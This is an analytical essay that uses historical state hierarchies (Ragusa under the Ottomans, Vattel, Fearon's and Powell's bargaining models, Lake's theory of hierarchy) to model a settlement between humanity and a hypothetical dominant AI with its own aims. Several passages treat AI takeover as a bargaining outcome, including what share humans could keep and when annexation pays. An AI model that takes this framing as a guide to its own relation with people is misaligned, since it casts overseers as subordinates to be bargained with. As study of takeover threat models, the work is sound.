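# Hierarchy and vassalage between states as models for a settlement between humans and a dominant AI

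## What vassalage, tribute and protection mean

Vassalage, tribute and protection are relations in which a weak state defers to a strong one but still governs itself, at least in part. The Republic of Ragusa, an Adriatic merchant city that is now Dubrovnik in Croatia, had such a relation with the Ottoman Empire. *The Legal Position of the Dubrovnik Republic against Turkey* (Wróbel, 2024) recounts that Ragusa paid the sultan a yearly tribute from 1458, initially 1,500 ducats, and that he let its merchants trade in his lands on privileged terms. Ragusa had very little military strength compared with the Ottomans, and its envoys emphasized its weakness. According to *Diplomatic Relations Between the Ottoman Empire and the Republic of Dubrovnik* (2013), they hid the city's wealth and tearfully presented it as a poor and harmless tributary.

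The Ragusans chose their own government. A Great Council of some 300 to 400 patrician men elected all the officials and voted on the laws, and the rector, who headed the republic, held office for a month. Kunčević, in *Another most serene republic*, describes the bargain with the sultan as "fidelity" and tribute from the city in return for protection and trading rights. On his account, Ragusa was independent in practice until Napoleon conquered it in the early nineteenth century.

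States have lived under other states on very different terms, so to ask whether humans could live under a dominant AI on similar terms, we have to specify which terms we mean. A dominant AI is an AI system, or a coordinated group of them, that would very probably win a conflict with humanity.

### What the weaker state gives up

The general word for these relations is hierarchy, which means that one state has recognised authority over some of another's decisions. (The political scientist David Lake explains that authority as an exchange of order for deference.) The dominant state issues commands, and it expects the subordinate state to comply. Hierarchy is a matter of degree, so it helps to ask which decisions the subordinate has handed over. Five domains cover most of what historians argue about:

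- foreign policy, meaning whether the state can send envoys, sign treaties and stay out of other people's wars
- defence, meaning who commands the soldiers and whether foreign troops sit in the forts
- succession, meaning who picks the next ruler
- taxes, meaning who raises the money and who spends it
- internal law, meaning courts, legislation, religion and custom

A state's self-rule is whatever it still controls, in practice, across these five.

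A tributary sends regular gifts or payments as a mark of submission. The payment may be ruinous or merely ceremonial, and a tributary need not give up anything else. A vassal owes allegiance to an overlord, the suzerain, but keeps its own ruler and government. Allegiance commonly means sending troops and not siding with the suzerain's enemies. Some suzerains also confirm each new ruler, which gives them influence over the succession. A protectorate gives a protector control of its defence and foreign relations, usually by treaty, but keeps control of its internal affairs, at least under the treaty's terms.

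In an informal sphere of influence, the weaker state formally keeps authority over all five domains but knows that certain choices, such as an alliance with the great power's rival, would bring trouble. In an empire, at the far end of the scale, the dominant power has the final say in every domain. It may still leave daily government to local rulers, which historians call indirect rule. An imperial subject is then hard to distinguish from a vassal, and the difference depends largely on whether the local ruler holds office in his own right or because the empire put him there.

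| Relation | Foreign policy | Defence | Succession | Taxes | Internal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere of influence | Own, within limits the great power will tolerate | Own | Own, under outside pressure | Own | Own |
| Tributary | Mostly own | Own | Own, sometimes with formal investiture | Own, less the tribute | Own |
| Vassal | Must not oppose the suzerain | Own, but owes troops | Own, often subject to confirmation | Own, less any tribute | Own |
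| Protectorate | Protector's | Protector's | Own on paper | Own on paper | Own on paper |
| Empire | Empire's | Empire's | Empire appoints or approves | Empire's, or shared with local rulers | Empire's, or local law on sufferance |

These are the usual patterns, and real cases vary. Ragusa was both a tributary and a vassal, but it kept more than the table lists for a vassal. It stayed on excellent terms with the papacy and the Spanish Habsburgs, who were the sultan's enemies for much of the sixteenth century. It also had to accept an official, the emin, whom the Ottoman governor of Bosnia appointed to supervise the salt trade and customs formalities, as Yemişçi describes in *Legislation Applied to Ottoman Subjects in Dubrovnik Republic in the Classical Period*. No row of the table includes this kind of supervision.

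People have argued for five hundred years over whether Ragusa was a dependency under the sultan's supreme rule or an independent state that bought peace and trading rights with tribute. Kunčević (2013), in *Janus-faced Sovereignty*, thinks the choice is anachronistic, because Ragusans and Ottomans worked within separate legal cultures and understood the tribute in incompatible ways. If he is right, examining the relationship domain by domain is safer than trusting the name either party gave it.

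### Vattel on protected states

European jurists still had to decide which of these weak states counted as states. The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel took a generous view in *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758). A weak nation may pay for protection, supply its protector with troops and join in all his wars. It loses only some dignity and remains sovereign as long as it reserves "the right of administering her own government at pleasure". In the work's first book, *Of Nations Considered in Themselves*, Vattel treats tribute and feudal homage the same way, and says that paying tribute admits weakness but leaves sovereignty intact. He ranked the king of Naples among the principal sovereigns of Europe even though the king did homage to the pope for his kingdom.

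For Vattel, control of internal government isn't quite enough to make a people a state. The peoples whom Rome called friends and allies had their own laws and magistrates, but he denies that most of them were still real states, because they did not dare to make war or form alliances on their own and could not treat with other nations. Yet in a later chapter he cites Rome's Latin allies as a people who submitted and kept part of their sovereignty. The two passages don't fully agree, but the most natural way to reconcile them is to say that a sovereign state needs its own government and some capacity to deal with other states in its own name. A protectorate as defined above, which has handed over its foreign relations, would then probably fail the test, even though it too rests on a treaty of protection.

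Vattel also saw protection as a contract that either side could break. If the protector fails to protect the weaker nation, even because it is unable to, that nation recovers its liberty and may look for a better protector. Lucerne, for example, allied itself with the first three Swiss cantons when the dukes of Austria, who had a right of protection over the city, would not or could not defend it. If the protector takes more authority than the treaty allows, the weaker nation may treat the whole agreement as void. Vattel advises writing a clause to that effect into the treaty, because the powerful "are skilful in colouring over their enterprises". A protected nation that stays silent too long while its protector encroaches loses its claim, unless it can show that fear kept it quiet.

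Vattel's account concerns rights. Lucerne could turn to another power, but a state with only one great power in reach may have an excellent legal case against its protector and no means of acting on it. (Philosophers who write about non-domination ask whether self-rule that a protector could revoke at will is freedom at all.) Vattel doesn't explain why a much stronger power would choose to leave a weaker one anything. To explain that, we would need to know what the stronger power would lose by taking it.

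### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two states fight when war causes losses on both sides and both could do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the outcome the war would bring. Fearon makes this question precise with a small model, which also gives a first estimate of what a weak party can hope to keep.

Let the total value in dispute be 1. The dominant state D gets a share x and the subordinate state S gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, D wins with probability p and takes everything; otherwise S does. Fighting also reduces D's payoff by c_D and S's by c_S, measured on the same scale as the prize. On average, war is therefore worth p − c_D to D and 1 − p − c_S to S.

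D prefers a peaceful division to war when x is greater than p − c_D. S prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_S, or equivalently, when x is less than p + c_S. Both sides therefore prefer peace for any x between p − c_D and p + c_S, an interval called the bargaining range. Its width is c_D + c_S, the total cost of fighting, so if that total is positive, there is some division that both sides prefer to war.

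Fearon illustrates this with two equal players and $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with a 50 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

Now suppose the sides are unequal. D would win with probability 0.95, and fighting would reduce D's payoff by 0.03 and S's by 0.10. War is then worth 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92 to D, so D will accept no smaller share in peace. The upper end of the range would be 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05, but nobody can hold more than the whole, so the range stops at 1. S, the subordinate, can keep at most 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

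The 0.08 ceiling is the sum of S's 0.05 chance of winning and the further 0.03 that D would concede to avoid its losses from fighting. S's losses from fighting don't affect the ceiling, but they lower the floor. War is worth 1 − 0.95 − 0.10 = −0.05 to S, while surrendering everything is worth 0, so S would give up the entire prize rather than fight.

The number is also a ceiling, not a forecast. If D can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows S's position, it can demand everything and get it. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) give a gentler benchmark in *Causes of War*, a survey of this literature. When both sides know the balance of power, a division in proportion to military strength is acceptable to both, whatever each side's private costs of fighting. Here that would give S 0.05. The basic model doesn't determine which point in the range the two sides will settle on. Real states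 have paid to avoid war. In 238 BC, in an example Baliga and Sjöström mention, Carthage gave Rome Sardinia and 1,200 talents to avoid one.

The figure of 0.08 is less bleak than it looks, partly because the cost c_D is relative to how much D wants the prize. Fearon notes that if two states see little to gain from beating each other, their costs in the model are large even when neither expects much damage. If the war and its losses stayed the same but D valued what S has only three tenths as much, c_D would rise from 0.03 to 0.10, and the most that S can keep would rise from 0.08 to 0.15.

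The other feature is what the shares consist of. D insists on 0.92 of the prize as D values it. If the two sides care about different things, S might keep a share that is worth 0.08 to D but much more to S. A sultan could care a great deal about tribute and very little about who served as rector of Ragusa in a given month. The five domains can be traded separately, so one side could control foreign policy and the other internal law. Fearon makes the related argument that states can nearly always split an issue by paying each other or by linking it to another issue.

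He needs that point because divisibility is one of his three assumptions. The second is that leaders do not enjoy gambling, so they like a sure half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. The third is that there is a true probability of victory and both sides know there is, even if they estimate it differently. Differing estimates can prevent a settlement. In the $100 example, if each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, so no split will satisfy both. Baliga and Sjöström list further simplifications in their own version, including that each side acts as a single person and that war ends the game.

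The last of these is serious for vassals, who have to live beside the suzerain afterwards and may face a new demand every year. A deal inside the range can collapse if one side will later be strong enough to gain by breaking it, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. The calculation above covers only a single bargain, with p fixed.

### A settlement between humans and an AI

A settlement here means an arrangement short of war in which a dominant AI takes some things for itself and humans keep control of some of their own affairs. The parties might write it down, or it might rest on habit and expectation, as a sphere of influence does. There is something to settle only if the AI has its own aims and the power to pursue them, rather than simply doing what people ask, and if humans still make some decisions.

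The five domains also apply to a settlement with a dominant AI, with some changes. Foreign policy might become the freedom to deal with other AI systems or to build new ones. Defence would still be about who controls the weapons, and perhaps also the computers and networks they depend on. Taxes would become a question of how much land, energy and industry humans could go on using for their own purposes. Succession and internal law would hardly change, since the question would still be whether humans choose their own governments and make their own laws. An outcome could easily be good in one domain and terrible in another, which is hard to express with a single word like "takeover".

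It makes sense for writers on AI to draw on relations between unequal states, because more familiar models mostly assume conditions that would be missing between humans and a dominant AI. Courts enforce employment contracts, and the threat of a war that either side might win helps enforce treaties between equals. With a dominant AI, humans might have no higher authority to appeal to, and the outcome of a fight would be close to certain. Weak states have been in roughly that position many times, and some of them still bargained.

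Some writers on AI also use Fearon's model to ask whether a country would go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligent AI first, since the winner of such a race could break any promise it had made beforehand. In that version the parties are two states, and AI gives one of them a sudden advantage. If the AI itself takes the place of the stronger state, the problem becomes the one Ragusa had with the sultan, with p nearer to 1.

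## Hierarchy as an exchange of order for deference

In Fearon's model, two sides divide a prize that already exists, and the stronger one leaves something to the weaker one only to avoid the losses that fighting would bring. David Lake has argued since the 1990s that in many unequal relations between states, the dominant state supplies order, which its subordinates value, and they defer to it in return. The dominant state then gets compliance it would otherwise have to force from them case by case. If Lake is right, a state that took everything would lose this willing compliance, and weak states might keep more than their chances in a war would suggest.

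### Authority without a world government

*Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009) defines political authority as rightful rule. A ruler with authority has a right to give certain commands, and the ruled have a duty to obey if they can. The ruler may punish them if they don't. Power alone doesn't give a ruler this right. A robber can force people to hand over their wallets, but nobody thinks they have a duty to do so.

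Scholars of international relations have usually taken a formal-legal view of where the right comes from. Law exists first, and it gives authority to whoever holds an office. Lake's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was an actor until he won a recall election and became governor of California, with all the powers of the office. No law stands above states and appoints one of them to govern the rest. So on the formal-legal view no state can have authority over another, and all relations between states are anarchic. (In this literature "anarchic" means only that there is no higher authority, not that there is chaos.)

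Lake proposes relational authority instead. A ruler provides something of value, the ruled comply with the demands needed to provide it, and both sides regard those demands as rightful. He takes the idea from contract theories of the state and from anthropologists' work on emerging societies. *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes that reworks Lake's data, gives Mafia-like organisations as an example of informal order. They control their members and broker peace with rival groups without any legal right to do so.

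Lake accepts that the international system as a whole is anarchic, because there is no world government. But he thinks it is a mistake to infer that every relation within the system must be anarchic too. This is the fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. When a country's government has collapsed, a warlord may still rule one of its valleys. Similarly, the United States may have authority over Panama even though nobody governs the world.

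Thinking in formal-legal terms also makes it hard to say whether the United States is an empire. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, recalls that Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, told al-Jazeera that his country did not seek empires. On the same day, the historian Niall Ferguson gave a speech about an American empire that most Americans do not believe exists. Lake treats the question as one of degree, asking how many of another state's actions the United States can rightfully command.

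A subordinate state may accept commands about some kinds of action and treat everything else as its own business. It might agree, for example, not to ally with the dominant state's rivals, but refuse to fight in the dominant state's wars. If it later accepts that it must fight as well, the hierarchy has increased. Hierarchy is therefore a continuous variable, which runs from a fully sovereign state to one that can decide nothing for itself.

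Lake counts only the commands that a subordinate recognises as legitimate. On a strict reading, a state that obeys its neighbour in all five domains purely out of terror would not be in a hierarchy. Much of the dispute over his evidence arises because recognition is hard to observe. His 1996 version of the theory instead emphasised the dominant party's right to make "residual decisions", as quoted by Lanoszka (2011) in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*. These are decisions about whatever the agreement between the two parties doesn't settle. Granting that right is a large concession for a weak state, because no treaty covers everything.

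### What each side gives and gets

Lake borrows his definition of order from Hedley Bull, a theorist of international society. People have order when they are reasonably secure against violence, when others don't challenge their property constantly or without limit, and when they can expect others to keep promises. A dominant state supplies this to other states by deterring attackers, managing disputes between neighbours and enforcing rules of trade. (It isn't obvious what a dominant AI could offer under these headings, since humans already supply a good deal of such order to themselves.)

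Subordinates can then spend less on soldiers and trade freely with less fear of becoming dependent on an enemy. In return, they give up some control over their own decisions. A state that hosts foreign bases may become a target in a war it did not choose, as happened to Saudi Arabia when the United States launched attacks from its territory in 1991. A state that adopts the dominant state's currency also adopts its monetary policy. Some subordinates declare war out of deference. Nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into both world wars, and Lake thinks many such followers have no immediate interest in the conflict and send few troops or none.

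The dominant state pays for ships, aircraft and bases, and sometimes fights on others' behalf. Both states gain from the bargain only if the dominant state values compliance more than the resources it uses to produce order, and the subordinate state values that order more than the decisions it gives up.

Each side also has to keep its part of the exchange. If the dominant state never helped anyone, subordinates would stop treating its commands as binding, and it would lose authority even if its army stayed the same size. Lake thinks it only has to protect enough subordinates, often enough, that each expects to gain from the relationship on average. Dominant states keep some discretion over when to help, because an unconditional guarantee would tempt subordinates to pick fights. A subordinate that disobeys risks punishment, and other states are more likely to see the punishment as proper because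 the subordinate had accepted the dominant state's right to command.

The harder problem is restraint, because a state strong enough to keep order among its neighbours is also strong enough to rob them. *Embedded authority* (MacDonald, 2017) summarises Lake's earlier work, in which each partner in a security relationship risks being deserted in a crisis (abandonment), dragged into a war (entrapment) or pressed for more than it agreed to give (exploitation). A subordinate that runs down its army and gives up its other allies becomes more exposed to all three risks, so it needs good reason to expect restraint from the dominant state before taking those steps.

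According to the political scientist John Ikenberry, whose argument Lanoszka summarises, the United States passed up short-term opportunities to exploit weaker states after the Second World War. It worked through institutions that gave those states a voice and bound the United States to some rules. This needn't have been generous, because rules that win the assent of the weak can also entrench what the ruler already wanted. Lake thinks the United States damaged its own authority in 2003, when it invaded Iraq without the backing of lesser states.

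Still, an institution restrains a dominant state only if breaking the rules would cost it something. In Lake's theory the cost is the loss of willing compliance, which is large when the dominant state needs many others to cooperate and small when it needs nobody. (Even a sincere promise may not survive a change in relative power.)

### Why several subordinates strengthen the ruler

Hierarchies tend to cluster by region, and Lake thinks this is partly because order spills over. If a dominant state deters an attack on one country, the neighbours are safer too, even without having deferred to it. The dominant state wants them to defer in return. It can side with its existing subordinate in local disputes until the neighbours also submit to avoid being at a disadvantage. At the extreme, Lake says, it can threaten them directly.

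Postwar Europe is a partial example. By protecting West Germany, the United States also protected the countries to its west, and Washington feared that those countries would leave their defense to the Americans. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 therefore committed its members to "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid", and an annual review made them justify any shortfall in public. An American general commanded the alliance's forces in Europe. Washington could also threaten to rearm Germany without the other members if they didn't cooperate.

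Economies of scale have the same effect. Suppose, for illustration, that bases, ships and aircraft for a region cost a dominant state 10, that protecting each subordinate costs 1 more, and that each one's compliance is worth 4. With one subordinate, the dominant state loses 7. With four, it spends 14 and gets 16. With ten, it spends 20 and gets 40, so it could halve what it asks of each and still break even. Lake argues, without numbers, that a ruler with many subordinates can provide order while asking each to give up less sovereignty.

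The effect on legitimacy is probably the most important. For Lake, a ruler's authority over one subject always depends partly on the other subjects. A government can punish a tax evader because most other people accept its right to tax. Similarly, a dominant state can punish one subordinate if enough of the others approve.

In 1965 the United States invaded the Dominican Republic to prevent a possible leftist takeover. Within days the Organization of American States (OAS) created an Inter-American Peace Force, and some weeks later the operation became a multilateral mission under Brazilian command. The Latin American contingent never reached 14 per cent of the size of the American one, so its value was mainly symbolic. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, it sought and got the approval and participation of members of the Organization of Eastern Caribbean States.

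Cuba is a more revealing case because it no longer consented to US dominance. In 1962 the OAS declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, and only Cuba voted against. In 1964 it imposed mandatory sanctions on all trade with Cuba except food and medicine. It lifted them in 1975, and when Washington tightened its own sanctions from 1981, the OAS did not follow. So the other subordinate states could give US policy legitimacy and also withdraw it.

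Belonging to a large group of subordinates therefore has both advantages and disadvantages for a state. The terms may be easier, and the dominant state has a reputation to protect. But a state that wants to leave may face opposition from the dominant power and all its neighbours at once.

### Measuring American hierarchy

Lake tested the theory on US relations with other countries from 1950 to 2000. He built a security index and an economic index, each from two measures.

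| Measure | How Lake computes it | Highest in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | US military personnel in the country, divided by its population | Panama |
| Independent alliances | 1 divided by the number of allies that the US doesn't share, counting the country itself as one; 0 if it isn't a US ally | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
| Monetary dependence | Four steps: floating currency, crawling peg to the dollar, fixed rate, dollarisation or a currency board | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
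| Trade dependence | Trade with the US as a share of GDP, less similar shares for the other permanent members of the UN Security Council; never below 0 | Canada |

He scales each measure so that its highest value in 1995 equals 1, adds the two measures in each pair, and scales the sums the same way. On the resulting indices, Panama was the most subordinate country in security in 1995, and Canada was the most subordinate in economics.

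On Lake's alliance measure, a country whose allies are all allied with the United States too scores 1, the maximum, because it has no other ally to turn to. A country with three allies that are not American allies would score a quarter. Lake counts only formal treaties and admits that the measure therefore misses close American partners without one, such as Israel, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

Lake's *Regional hierarchy* sums up four effects. Subordinate states spend less of their national income on defence, and they are more open to trade, especially with other subordinates of the same dominant state. The dominant state is more likely to join a crisis on their side, and they are more likely to join a war once the dominant state has entered it. The full tests are in his book *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). According to Lake's data page for the book, some tests compare countries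 year by year, while others compare crises, pairs of countries, or coalitions.

The finding on defence spending is the one that others have checked most directly. *Rules and Enforcement* reanalyses Lake's 2007 data with a different statistical model, a quasi-Poisson regression, which suits spending figures that bunch near zero. It controls for income, democracy, military capabilities, other alliances and any dispute involving the country that year. The coefficient on security hierarchy is −1.46, with a standard error of 0.50.

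The coefficient in this kind of model gives a proportional change. A one-point difference in security hierarchy is associated with defence spending about 77 per cent lower as a share of GDP (e to the power −1.46 is about 0.23), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 38 to about 91 per cent lower. A full point is a huge difference, equal to the gap between no subordination and Panama's level in 1995. A tenth of a point is associated with spending about 14 per cent lower.

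Economic hierarchy had no clear relation to defence spending in the same regression (coefficient 0.12, standard error 0.24). Lake had found the same and suggested that he might have measured economic hierarchy badly, or that trading heavily with the United States doesn't bring a state US protection. The second explanation fits the theory rather well, because a state's benefit would then depend on which decisions it had handed over.

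*Rules and Enforcement* also tests whether subordinates start fewer militarised disputes, which Lake's article did not, and finds that they do. The coefficient on security hierarchy is −0.96, with a standard error of 0.41, so a full extra point on the scale goes with about 62 per cent lower odds of starting a dispute. The predicted yearly probability falls from as much as 8 per cent at the bottom of the scale to less than 1 per cent near the top. However, few countries were ever near the top, and the chapter calls for more robustness checks.

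### What the correlations leave open

Lake reports in a footnote that the coefficients on hierarchy typically stop being statistically significant when he lets each region have its own baseline. He doesn't take this as a refutation, because most of the variation in American hierarchy lies between regions, so a regional baseline absorbs the effect he wants to measure. That is a fair reply, but the data are then equally compatible with other regional explanations. Central American countries may spend little on defence because the United States protects them, or because no other great power is close enough to threaten them.

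Lake's comparison of whole regions has the same limit: he says it shows correlation, not causation. Around 2000, North America and Western Europe had high average levels of American hierarchy and very little fear of war. South Asia and southern Africa had almost no American security hierarchy, and states there still expected violence. Lake contrasts Argentina and Brazil, which developed rules for managing their rivalry under American protection, with India and Pakistan, which did not. The main anomaly is ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which became a working security organisation only after the Americans had left Vietnam.

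Later work complicates the defence finding. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2015) looked at American troops in the surrounding region as well as in the country itself. Among NATO allies, larger regional deployments went with higher defence spending, and troops on a member's own soil strengthened this association. This would be surprising if protection simply let subordinates save money, but it makes more sense if NATO members are expected to contribute to the common defence in return for protection, as the treaty's self-help clause suggests. *The Security Benefits of Hegemony*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, identifies problems in Lake's coding but suggests that he is probably right about defence spending.

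On balance, the evidence makes it likely that states under American protection behave differently from other states, and that many of them gain something. The evidence on why they comply is much weaker.

### Consent or fear

A state may obey because it fears punishment, because it benefits from obeying, or because it believes it ought to. Lanoszka takes this division from the political scientist Ian Hurd. In Lake's theory, belief must explain at least some of the obedience, since authority without a felt obligation would only be a beneficial arrangement. But all three motives can produce the same behaviour. Goodhart (2021) complains that scholars often infer legitimacy from the support that an order receives, although subordinates can have other reasons to support it.

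The objection applies to each of Lake's measures. He treats long-standing bases as a sign that the host has accepted American influence, and a long failure to find other trading partners as tacit consent. A country that was frightened or had no alternatives might look the same. A Soviet version of the index would presumably have placed East Germany near the top, with its large Soviet garrison and no allies outside the bloc. Lanoszka adds that closer observation can't solve the problem. When one side is far stronger, coercion is always possible, and even a state that agrees willingly may have had no other option. He proposes asking instead whether the dominant state polices the other's choices and controls its status, an idea he takes from republican political theory.

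Lake can reply that he measured more or less discretionary ties, which governments could have loosened. He has also never claimed that authority excludes force, since his definition of it includes the right to punish. And fear alone doesn't easily explain the findings as a whole. A government that was merely afraid of the United States might disarm on command, but it would have less reason to open its economy. However, empires defend their possessions too, so American help in a crisis doesn't show that the state it helps has consented.

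A better test is what happens when a subordinate tries to leave. France withdrew from NATO's integrated command in 1966 and told American forces to leave, and they did. Hungary tried to leave the Soviet bloc in 1956, and Soviet troops crushed the attempt. By this standard, much of Western Europe was in something like the exchange Lake describes, and Eastern Europe was not. The Caribbean fits his model less well, because by his own account the United States disciplined subordinates there that threatened to leave what he calls its informal empire. In the same decades, the United States seems to have run one hierarchy largely by consent and another with a good deal of force.

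A subordinate state's reason for complying matters even if it is better off under either arrangement than it would be alone. A dominant state that relies on fear or profit needs only enough restraint to keep its threats credible or its payments high enough. If compliance depends partly on subordinates believing that its authority is legitimate, abusing one of them can lead others to stop obeying.

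### Other hegemons and wider networks

All of these numbers come from one country in one half-century, and that country was a rich democracy with an interest in open trade. Lake says he tailored the measures to the modern system and doesn't claim they are universally valid. He also concedes, as Lanoszka notes, that the theory may not fit Soviet relations with the satellites in Central and Eastern Europe. This concession is serious because, according to Wikisum's notes on his 1996 article, Lake began by asking why the United States chose an alliance after 1945 when the Soviet Union, a great power in similar circumstances, chose an informal empire. A theory of exchange explains the American choice better than the Soviet one.

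Lake thinks Russia regulates conflict among its neighbours much as the United States does in the Americas, although he has no comparable data for Russia. Chinese tribute provides evidence over a longer period. But the coefficients estimated for the United States are not reliable for a dominant party with different aims or fewer needs.

Lake conceded in his 1999 book *Entangling Relations*, which MacDonald quotes, that hierarchies both sides negotiate voluntarily may be nearly too burdensome for the dominant state. In such cases he emphasised "coercion by technologically superior polities". If a large technological lead makes force easier than agreement, the exchange theory is least reliable where the gap between the parties is widest, as it would be with a dominant AI.

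MacDonald himself objects to the picture of two parties striking a deal. He agrees that hierarchy is an authority relationship and not mere inequality, but he thinks dominant actors establish it more through informal practices and subtle manipulation than through anything like a contract. He also thinks they depend on intermediaries who share in the authority. Whoever controls access to other people, or can broker between groups with no direct ties, can gain power over both sides. Much of his historical material comes from British India, where the East India Company relied on local soldiers, bankers and commercial agents.

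On this view, a state could become subordinate without agreeing to it, because its bankers and soldiers had each made their own arrangements with the outsider. *Beyond anarchy* also argues for a relational approach and considers, among other things, how much the terms of rule differ between subordinates. A ruler who makes a separate bargain with each subordinate may find it easier to keep them from uniting.

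Lake's regional theory partly answers this, since it makes American authority depend on the support that subordinates give the ruler against one another. It leaves out the network inside each state. The two accounts are compatible if exchange explains why people comply and networks determine who gets to bargain. Including networks still changes the forecast, because an exchange between two states breaks down when one of them stops benefiting, while a network may hold as long as the intermediaries benefit.

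### Bargains with elites

In *Regional hierarchy*, the bargain is officially between the dominant state and the citizens of the subordinate one, who collectively hand over authority. The grant binds all of them, including those who opposed it. Critics asked what happens when the citizens disagree. *The domestic consequences of hierarchy in international relations*, a 2012 thesis, objects that this research had treated states as single units, leaving little known about how hierarchy affects politics inside them, even though great powers sometimes use violence there.

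Lake had come to a similar view by 2013. In *Legitimating Power*, he argues that hierarchy creates winners and losers within the subordinate state and affects what kind of regime it has. These effects depend largely on the size of the gains from hierarchy and on whether the society already wants policies close to US preferences.

He developed this into a full theory in *Indirect Rule* (2024). A dominant state allies with a sympathetic group in the subordinate state and helps it hold power, and the group adopts policies that the dominant state prefers. Suppose that policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, and that the dominant state wants 1, most citizens want 0.3, and an elite faction wants 0.7. Left alone, the country would choose a policy near 0.3. With foreign support, the faction takes power and chooses 0.7. Policy moves about 0.4 closer to what the dominant state wants and 0.4 further from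 what most citizens want, while the faction gets both office and its preferred policy.

If most citizens had wanted 0.65, the dominant state would have had little to gain from interfering and could have left the choice to elections. This probably explains some of the difference between Western Europe after 1945 and the book's other cases, which are Central America and the Caribbean in the early twentieth century and the Arab Middle East since 1979.

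Indirect rule has drawbacks for the dominant state too. In a review of the book, Fordham lists the expense of keeping the faction in power and the risk that the faction will pull its patron into unwanted conflicts at home or abroad. Supporting one faction also leaves the opposition worse off, which creates hostility towards the patron. Lake expects dominant states to choose indirect rule when they have large country-specific assets at risk, such as a canal or an oil concession, and when governing through the faction takes few resources. Fordham finds the mechanism persuasive, and thinks it explains why anti-American feeling is common in some countries that are official allies and why American support for democracy abroad has been half-hearted. But he doubts that it is the only process at work, because resistance took such different forms in the three regions.

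*Indirect Rule* thus accepts much of the criticism but still treats hierarchy as an exchange, one that benefits fewer people. It also suggests that when a subordinate state keeps its own government, we should look at what keeps the local ruler in power. He may formally control succession, taxes and internal law, yet hold his position only because a foreign patron prefers him to whomever his people would have chosen.

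## The view that self-rule lasts only while taking more is costly

A strong state that believes it owes its neighbour nothing may still leave the neighbour's government alone because it expects to lose too much by taking over. On this view, a subordinate keeps only what the dominant state would be worse off for seizing. People who hold this view expect abuse wherever the dominant state would gain from it, and think a long period of good treatment shows only that seizure has not yet become worthwhile. Lake, by contrast, expects a ruler who abuses subordinates to lose authority.

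The view is hard to refute in this loose form, because its defenders can always say that any self-rule that survived was too costly to take away. Adding the costs to the bargaining model makes the view more useful, because we can then see what happens when they change.

### The cost of direct rule

In the basic model, D loses c_D by fighting a war and wins the whole prize with probability p. But a conqueror also has to govern what it has won. It needs tax collectors who know who owns which field, judges whom people will obey and soldiers to put down revolts. If direct rule wastes a fraction g of the prize, war is worth p(1 − g) − c_D to D, and S can keep at most 1 minus that amount in peace.

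With p = 0.95 and c_D = 0.03, as before, S can keep at most 0.08 if direct rule would waste none of the prize (g = 0). If direct rule would waste 30 per cent, conquest is worth 0.95 × 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.635, so S can keep at most 0.365. If it would waste only 10 per cent, conquest is worth 0.825 and S can keep at most 0.175.

This calculation does not depend on what D thinks of S. Suppose D builds roads, takes a census and trains clerks who speak the local language, so that g falls from 0.30 to 0.10. S's ceiling drops by more than half, even though D is no more hostile and its army is no stronger. A similar change may be part of why Britain annexed Indian states and Japan annexed Korea.

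When g is 0.30, most of S's ceiling comes from the waste. S's chance of winning contributes 0.05, D's losses from fighting contribute 0.03, and the waste contributes 0.285. If D were certain to win and could fight for free, S could still keep up to g. (A dominant AI would by definition be very likely to win, so the cost of running human affairs directly could matter much more than humanity's military prospects.)

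*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses an expression of the same form, p(1 − d), but there d is the fraction that fighting destroys. The two quantities can change independently. More precise weapons might let a conqueror take a city intact, but the conqueror would still have to collect the city's taxes.

A high g protects local government better than it protects any particular local ruler. D could win a war, depose the ruler and install a more obedient one, which would probably waste less than sending its own officials. A country might therefore keep its own courts and customs even if D repeatedly deposed its rulers.

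The cost of direct rule explains why D doesn't annex S, but it doesn't protect S from heavy tribute. A suzerain may leave S its council and courts while taking nearly everything they collect. If D keeps tribute low, it must have another reason.

Finally, the people who decide on an annexation may not be the ones who bear the losses. Powell models a state with two factions, in which winning a war helps the ruling faction stay in power. Suppose the faction out of power gets a fifth of whatever the state has. The ruling faction has an even chance of staying in power if it settles, and an 80 per cent chance if it fights and wins. Let p be 0.95 and let war destroy a tenth of the prize. Settling for a share x is then worth 0.50x to the ruling faction, while fighting is worth about 0.58, so it would fight even if S offered the entire prize. "Costly" in this view therefore has to mean costly to whoever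 decides.

### Promises that the stronger side would break

So far p has stayed fixed. When p is about to change, a deal can fail because one side will later gain by breaking it. Powell reduces this commitment problem to a single condition. Two sides divide a pie of size 1 every year and value next year's pie at δ times this year's. The discount factor δ is below 1 and is higher for more patient players. Either side can fight at any time. Fighting destroys a fraction d of that year's pie and every later one, and the winner gets all that remains.

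Suppose side 1 is weak now and will be much stronger next year. Side 2 could get a good expected share by fighting now, so side 1 has to offer it at least as much. Side 1 can hand over all of this year's pie and promise large shares of later ones. But once it is strong, it will not settle for less than it could win by fighting, and side 2 knows this. If this year's pie and the promises side 2 can believe are worth less to side 2 than fighting now, it attacks. Both sides would have done better under a deal that side 1 couldn't break.

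In general, bargaining fails when the shift in power in one period is larger than the surplus that peace would save. If both sides are very patient, war would destroy a share d of everything, and side 1's chance of winning will rise by Δ, then side 2 attacks when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. That takes a rise of about 11 percentage points if war would destroy 10 per cent, and about 43 points if it would destroy 30 per cent.

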